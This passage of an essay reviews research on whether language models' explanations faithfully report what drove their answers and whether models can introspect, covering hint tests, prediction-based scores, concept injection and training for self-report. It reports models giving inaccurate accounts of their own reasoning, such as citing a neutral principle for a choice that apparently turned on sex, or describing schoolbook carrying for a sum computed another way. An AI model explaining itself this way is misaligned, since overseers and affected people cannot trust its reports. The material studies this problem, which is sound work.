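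Smaller models still do badly at this. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words and phrases into questions for two eight-billion-parameter models. Before special training, whether a model's explanation mentioned an insertion was almost uncorrelated with whether the insertion had changed its answer.

These tests show that a model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer. But they have the same limitation as the stocking study, because nobody would offer a run of (A)s as a good reason for an answer. Many hint tests also count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint would get a perfect score even if it had ignored most of them.

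### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues test explanations without planted hints. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and cites his age. If age affected the answer, reading the explanation should help someone predict what the model will say about a similar but younger patient.

They test this with a second model, the predictor. It sees the first patient, the first model's answer, and a second patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ the share with them, the score is:

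(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they make no difference, and negative if they make predictions less accurate. For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The score is therefore (0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725), or about 0.35, so explanations removed roughly a third of the predictors' errors.

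Mayne and colleagues' study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets about health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. Larger Qwen 3 models scored higher than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models.

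The scores averaged 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, where several smaller models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

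This looks much like the manager's mistake, since the model gave a respectable principle for a choice that seems to have depended on sex. Explanations misled all five predictors in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. But most of these failures don't seem to be attempts to hide bias. When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. If race hardly affected the answers, though, there would have been little to hide. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most.

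Part of the improvement may depend little on the explanations' content. Without explanations, all the predictors overestimated how often the answer would change. The worst wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in 20% when given the explanation. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations correct the predictors' errors. But a confident explanation of almost any kind might make a predictor less likely to predict a change. The two strongest predictors needed less correction, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

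An explanation can also help with prediction by describing the model's general tendencies, without giving the reason for a particular answer. The scores are also averages, so a method that is right on average may still be wrong about the one candidate the colleague at the institute wants to know about.

For the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations given to users (135 words on average) were more useful for prediction than the models' chains of reasoning (722 words on average). The researchers suggest that only the explanations were written in response to a request for the important factors, and that a predictor may miss those factors in a long chain of reasoning.

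### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests work for language models. Most of these tests involve changing the input and checking whether the answer changes. The tests rely on three assumptions that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg identified in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail.

The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A language model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, and models that perform equally well may give very different explanations. The second assumption is that a model decides similar cases similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so if a researcher deletes a phrase and the answer changes, the phrase's meaning may not have caused the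 change.

The third assumption is that each part of the input contributes separately. But a model may rely on what it learned in training and largely disregard the input. Some models still judge a review positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion.

These are good reasons to distrust a test that deletes one word and runs the model once. They are weaker objections to Mayne and colleagues' method, which uses real cases and lets two features change together. One model's score stayed between 26% and 30% across three rewordings of the prompt. The researchers also estimated that someone who knew one Qwen 3 model's most likely answer to every question would score about 78%. The model's explanations scored about 36%, so most of the shortfall was not due to chance.

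A harder problem is that any test that works by changing the input can miss a ground that has a substitute. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that an explanation is not faithful if it cites certain words and the answer stays the same without them. But suppose Ruth had also read a forecast of rain that night. She would have thought the streets were wet even if she had not heard the rain, yet the sound of the rain may have been what convinced her. Similarly, in the reviews example, a model might use the opinion words when they are there and guess when they aren't.

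Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether explanations are useful as well as whether they are faithful. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. That seems sensible, and the doctor could assess those arguments without knowing what produced them. But such arguments would not help the rejected candidate, who wants to know why the model turned her down. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

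### A tool that does nothing

Another kind of test changes only how the prompt describes the situation. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model had to rate how unpleasant its state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool that did nothing, though its description said it would clear "internal caches" and restore a neutral state.

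After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none had completed the task. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings started low, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect on every model and none on Claude Opus 4.5. The first tool's soothing description was enough to produce the full drop, even when the tool returned a neutral message.

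Szeider offers two interpretations. The models may have written what fitted the description without anything relevant changing inside them. Or the description may have changed how they processed the task, and the ratings correctly reflected that change, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. The text the models were given changed even though the task didn't, so we can't assume that their internal states stayed the same.

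In another condition, Szeider told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words such as "strain" and "baseline" as cosmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it. The second interpretation explains the lowered ratings less well here, because the models were told to rate their progress and had made none.

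This experiment tested reports of states, not reasons, so it doesn't show that a model's explanation for rejecting a candidate is wrong. But it casts doubt on explanations that appeal to such states. If a model reports that it stopped checking an application because it felt confident, we would want to know whether a "confidence boost" tool that did nothing could have produced the same report.

### Can models learn to explain themselves?

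Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that hint tests show what a model mentions without being asked, not what it could report if asked. They adapted the method of comparing stated and recovered weights, and made sure common sense would not help the models guess the answers.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. A computer gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. Afterward, the models' choices closely followed the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine being a character making a choice and to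 say how heavily they were weighing each feature.

The stated weights correlated with the recovered ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, gave weights almost unrelated to them. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, somewhat below those for people choosing homes.

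The training also helped the models report more accurately on preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas about questions such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation between stated and recovered weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

So a model can describe a pattern in its choices that nobody has described to it, but it is less clear that it does so by examining how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues say they take no position on this, because training a model to choose in a certain way may also dispose it to describe itself that way. A simpler possibility is that the model learned from the examples that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, as a reader might from a story, and used this fact both to choose for him and to describe his tastes. The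 second round of training may also have taught it how to use the scale, which would improve its reports about Jean Valjean too.

Cheah and colleagues tried to train models to mention, in their ordinary explanations, what influenced their answers. One of their examples is a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, was trying to be helpful or to take the credit. A model might answer that he was trying to be helpful, but switch to the other answer if the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late". Its explanation should mention the secrecy only if the word changes the answer.

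The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of output it rewards more likely. They rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer, or for leaving out one that had not. They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores zero.

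After training, the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on a set of questions the models had not trained on. But the training did not carry over well from one kind of insertion to another. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B improved a little on phrases expressing the user's opinion, but not the other way round. Qwen3-8B did not improve in either direction.

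When Cheah and colleagues instead trained models simply on examples with the right answers, the models became good at reporting whether an insertion had changed their answer, with a correlation of over 0.66. Yet they still left influential insertions out of their explanations, even when the prompt asked them to explain their decisions. A model that omits an influence may therefore be able to identify it when asked about it directly. The shoppers in the stocking study, by contrast, did no better when the interviewer asked them directly.

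### Access or resemblance?

A model might become good at explaining its answers because it can use information about itself that others lack, or because it can guess what would influence a model like itself. Researchers usually test which is true by comparing it with another model. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to prompts, and found that each predicted its own answers better than other models could.

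Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison for explanations. They replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and measured how much the replacement helped the predictors. The table shows the scores for the three most capable models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
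|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its answers better than another model's explanations did. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned her low pay, junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave her more education and more time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

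Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to how they decide. The Gemma 3 models write no separate chain of reasoning, so consulting one can't explain why their own explanations are more useful than another model's. But the difference is small. Another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what makes these explanations useful doesn't require privileged access.

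The remaining tenth might be due to resemblance. GPT-5.2 tends to give weight to how long someone has been in a job. If it works out from the employee's record what would make a person leave, it will probably mention her short time there, which will help predict its other answers. This is the transparency method, and it works here because the same tendencies shape the answer and the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has different tendencies, so its explanation is a worse guide to GPT-5.2's answers, even if neither model has any record of what produced its own answer.

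A fairer comparison would use an outsider that closely resembles the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a question would change if a hint were missing. They based the correct explanations on the model's answers before training, and penalised the model for changing those answers during training. Its answers still changed somewhat, so for some questions the explanations it was learning from no longer described it.

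On those questions, Qwen's explanations fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when it judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit and 63% when it decided whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the answers changed much more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The effect still appeared when all the training explanations described a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, but Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

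Guo and colleagues checked whether the new behaviour was just easier to describe by training another copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first model's new answers and explanations. This copy was right about the first model 78.5% of the time, less often than the first model was right about itself. The copy also explained its own behaviour better than the first model's, even though it had been trained to explain the first model's.

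This is better evidence of a real advantage, because the two models started out identical. But the advantage may be in knowing what one would do rather than why one did something. A model asked how its answer would change without the hint could work out what it would answer then and report the result. Plunkett and colleagues raise the same worry about Binder's experiment. Such predictions would explain why the explanations keep up with changes in behaviour, and why changes inside the network that shift the answer tend to shift the explanation too. The models also learned only one narrow form of explanation for each task, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that the models are aware of their own reasoning.

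Ruth could do something similar. If her neighbour asks whether she would still think the streets were wet if it had not rained, she can imagine a dry night and see what she concludes. But if she had also read the weather report, she would still expect wet streets, and would not learn whether the rain or the report had convinced her.

The same limitation suggests a harder test for models. Researchers could train two copies of a model to give the same answers to every variation of a question, but from different considerations. Each copy could then predict the other's answers as well as its own. If each could still correctly identify the consideration it had used, the resemblance between them would not explain its success.

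## Do language models read their own internal states when they explain themselves?

Someone adding 36 and 59 in her head may think that the answer is somewhere in the nineties and must end in 5. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, does something similar. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the sum through the network's features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They found two paths running side by side:

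- On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the precise path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This schoolbook calculation gives a good reason to think that 95 is correct. But when the researchers traced how the model had produced the answer it was explaining, they found the same two paths.

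The model correctly reported the numbers it started from but misdescribed how it got from them to the answer, so it lacked link awareness. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" are intermediate results of the kind a person could report, unlike the processing in Ruth's eardrums, so it seems fair to expect the model to report them. It reported carrying a 1 instead. The model had learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but had learned to add by a different route, so there was no particular reason for its explanation to match its method.

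This result comes from one sum in one small model. It shows that a model can give a wrong account of its own calculation, but not that models never have access to their internal states.

### What would count as access?

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) set a modest standard, on which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan don't count this as introspection because they think the model was imitating what human writers say about their work.

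They do count a second case, which involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted that this was simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer, so the temperature and the answer were causally linked in the right way.

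This is much like the process Carruthers describes, except that the model interprets a sentence anyone can read, whereas Ruth interprets her inner speech. Comșa and Shanahan say their definition fits accounts of this kind.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she reads it and says she has a fever, her temperature has helped cause an accurate report, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore say a model introspects only if it has privileged access, meaning that its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

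One study tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second study, each model judged the temperature used to generate its own sentences and other models' sentences. Its judgments were no better than chance, and no better for its own sentences than for the others'.

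So these models seem to have relied on the style of the sentence, as an outsider would. But temperature is hard for a model to detect. The network has no direct access to the setting, so at best it could detect that it had given many of the words a low probability, and a single short sentence provides little evidence of this. A model could fail this test and still have access to states inside the network.

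Under the clause about computation, a model might also stop counting as introspective if engineers found a way to read its states from outside with less computation. This is odd, because nothing in the model would have changed. Song and colleagues could accept this result, since they mainly want to know when asking a model would tell us more than an external evaluator could.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that introspection takes more than privileged access. It also requires a representation that is *about* another representation, with a content such as "my answer was a guess". Armstrong, Rosenthal, and Nichols and Stich have this kind of self-knowledge in mind, and the monitoring model needs it. Using an internal state is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. When it classifies a review as favourable, it uses a representation of the review's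 tone, but nobody would call that introspection.

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it reads its own internal states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity inside the network passed a threshold. The rule would detect alterations reliably and have privileged access to them, without representing any state as its own.

### A thought about dust

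To test whether a model can report an internal state, researchers first need to know what state it is in. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, deals with this by creating the state through concept injection, which changes the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network processes text).

1. Lindsey asks the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and records its activations just before it replies.
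2. He subtracts the average activations for other words. What remains represents dust in particular.
3. He tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and asks whether it detects one. Meanwhile, he adds the representation of dust to its activations.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it detected a thought about dust. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported a thought before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

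At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials where Lindsey injected nothing, it never claimed to detect a thought. During injections, it still answered no to unrelated questions where no was the usual answer, so the injections did not simply make it more inclined to say yes.

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting any thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had clearly affected what it wrote, but it did not report the concept as a thought. The model also did much worse when Lindsey did not explain the experiment to it. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 42% of the time with injections and 20% without, but only two answers out of 50 suggested that it had recognised the concept.

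Lindsey thinks that a model's description of a state shows introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate, the state must have caused it, and the state must not have caused it through text the model had already written. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state, not just from a tendency to say the word. Lindsey accepts that his experiments don't directly establish that the fourth condition is met. He argues indirectly that a tendency to say "dust" would explain why the model says "dust", but not why it first says "yes" when asked whether it detects anything. That seems right, but the model might be detecting something simpler than a thought about dust.

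### Something unusual

Other researchers have since found similar effects in models whose internals are open to inspection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. The alteration ended before the model was asked the question, but it still affected the answer.

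In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with two of the largest open models. They found that the models could tell that something unusual had happened but couldn't reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept. They think that when a model named the right concept, it did so because the injection made it likely to talk about that concept anyway, though it may also have detected that something was unusual. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

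Some of Lindsey's own results fit their account. When he injected random patterns, which represent nothing in particular, at a much greater strength, Opus 4.1 detected 9 out of 100. The words it named seemed arbitrary, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up.

It is also unclear whether the models detect the injection itself. In Lindsey's design, "someone injected a thought" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt's wording pushes the model towards a concept but nobody alters its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models because nobody outside Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

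This is a good reason to doubt that the models were detecting injections as such, but a weaker reason to doubt that they were detecting something about their own states. A misleading prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that reports an unusual state after reading one may be right about the state but wrong about its source. People make similar mistakes, as when a participant in Maier's experiment credited the wrong hint. But the threshold rule would produce the same error, so the result doesn't show that the models represent their states as their own.

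The same researchers also re-examined another kind of experiment, where a model sees sentences with labels calculated from its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Models can do this, but their success doesn't show that they are reading their activations, because simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. The classifiers play the part of Ruth's neighbour. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell to little better than it would have been if the model had always chosen the more common label.

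### Information that never reaches the answer

A model might contain the information that something inside it has changed and still be unable to report it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested this in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave the models ordinary benchmark questions, altering one part of the network's computation on some runs and nothing on others (the "sham" runs), then asked the models whether their computation had changed.

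Suppose we take one altered run and one sham, and guess that the altered run is the one where the model's answer points more strongly to a change. If the answers carried no information, we would be right half the time, counting ties as half right. The main result is that, over 11,216 such pairs, this guess was right 50.07% of the time.

In two of the models, however, a simple classifier Ferrara trained on the activations could tell altered runs from shams with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. The information needed to distinguish them was still available in the last layer before the model produced its answer. After Ferrara trained one model to report such changes, it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams in a test with kinds of alteration it had not seen in training.

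These results may not conflict with Lindsey's. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's experiments and were the most capable models he tested, whereas Ferrara's models are fairly small. Ferrara also altered several kinds of thing inside the network, and many of these changes may be harder to put into words than a concept such as dust. The trained model shows only that a network can acquire a reporting mechanism, and that mechanism may be as simple as the threshold rule.

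One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it also had to report its confidence, which was lower on altered runs. Anyone guessing from that confidence would have picked out the altered run about 65% of the time. The drop in confidence is rather like the signals studied in metacognition research, though Ferrara's result doesn't show that it leads the model to stop and check. If a model rejected a job applicant and reported low confidence, the institute might sensibly look at the application again, but it would not learn what had gone into the decision.

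### Choosing and reporting with the same machinery

When a model states its reasons correctly, its explanation may depend on what produced its answer, or it may be right for some other reason. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the network to find out which. As in Plunkett's earlier study, they trained a model on the choices of invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine, but never trained it to report the characters' preferences.

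The model, a Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could say how it was choosing.

| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of stated with recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between these two stages, the information about preferences seems to have moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the machinery for putting things into words already existed, but could use the preferences only if they were stored early enough. To check this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller Qwen3 model. The model reported its preferences much more accurately than when they trained later layers too.

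They then asked whether models that report accurately use the same parts of the network to choose and to report. Starting from each of the two stages in the table, they added a small set of new weights and trained it on the preferences of one new character. This gave them 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later stage reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. They then compared the two patterns, with a similarity of 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others.

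Since these are only estimates, the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the model did the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their performance.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes, but it has clear limits. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a researcher could not reliably tell from a particular model's score whether its reports were accurate. All the accurate models in this comparison also started from the stage with more training, and longer training might make tasks share parts of the model for other reasons. Atkinson and colleagues also note that a model could report accurately without using the parts that produced the behaviour. They call such a model a "correct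 confabulator". The Ruth who cites the rain would be one if she had gone by the rain but only guessed that she had.

### Is a shared cause a monitor?

The washing-machine results don't show that the model monitors its own choosing, because a shared cause could produce both its choices and its reports. The researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so the model had no earlier choice to look back on when it reported its weights. A stored preference against noise could lead the model to pick the quieter machine in one conversation and to report a large negative weight on noise in another.

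The self-conscious inference view does not seem to fit better, although it also does without a separate observing state. It holds that nobody can draw a conclusion for a reason without being aware of that reason. After 1,000 steps, however, the model was already choosing well but could hardly report its preferences at all. Its awareness, if that is the right word, came later and depended on where the network stored the information.

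Marcus would in any case object to the comparison. He says that artifacts which convincingly imitate human conversation "are not necessarily reasoners in the sense at issue". Two tasks can rely on the same weights in a system that understands nothing. This leaves open whether some language model could be a reasoner in his sense, but similarity scores would not persuade him that one is.

The result is closest to the transparency method, because the same stored preference may guide both the model's choices and its reports. If so, the reports should be wrong in the same cases as that method. Suppose Samsa dislikes noise and high prices, and a model rejects a machine that is noisy and expensive. Those preferences would lead the model to cite both the noise and the price, even if it rejected the machine only because of the noise.

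### From an odd thought to a reason

Concept injection concerns what is happening in the network at the time, but a model that detects an injected thought about dust has at best something like premise awareness. The basic experiment can't test link awareness, because the injected thought leads to nothing except the report.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing this. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect.

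So the model made some use of an earlier internal state, as it could if it had a record of what it was about to say, and didn't rely only on whether "bread" was a sensible answer. The people at Lund who accepted the wrong photograph apparently had no such record, or didn't consult it. However, when the model accepted the word, it also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, when the real cause was the injection. It had some access to what it had been going to say, but no access that we know of to the reason.

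An experiment about reasons would have to connect the injected concept to a judgment. Suppose the model at the research institute is reading an application, and researchers inject the concept of unreliability. In some cases this changes its recommendation from "interview" to "reject", and in others it would have rejected the candidate anyway. The researchers can tell these cases apart by running the model again without the injection. If the model can only detect odd thoughts, it should mention unreliability about equally often in both kinds of case. If it has link awareness, it should cite unreliability as its reason mainly when the injection changed the outcome. A cautious experimenter would also give a second model the application and the recommendation, to see how often an outsider guesses the same reason.

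### Would a monitor be conscious?

A model could pass that test without having any subjective experience. The test concerns what information reaches the model's answers, and Block's distinction between monitoring and experience applies to machines as much as to people. Lindsey does not address whether AI systems have subjective experience, and he warns that the remarks his models added about how an injected thought felt may be embellishment. Comșa and Shanahan likewise separate the processes that produce a self-report from any experience that might accompany them.

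Someone who accepts a higher-order theory of consciousness might be more interested in a monitor, but would still have to decide whether a network's representation of its own state is awareness in the relevant sense. The threshold rule shows that a very simple mechanism can produce the right reports. Even a perfect monitor would give those who reject higher-order theories no reason to change their minds about experience.
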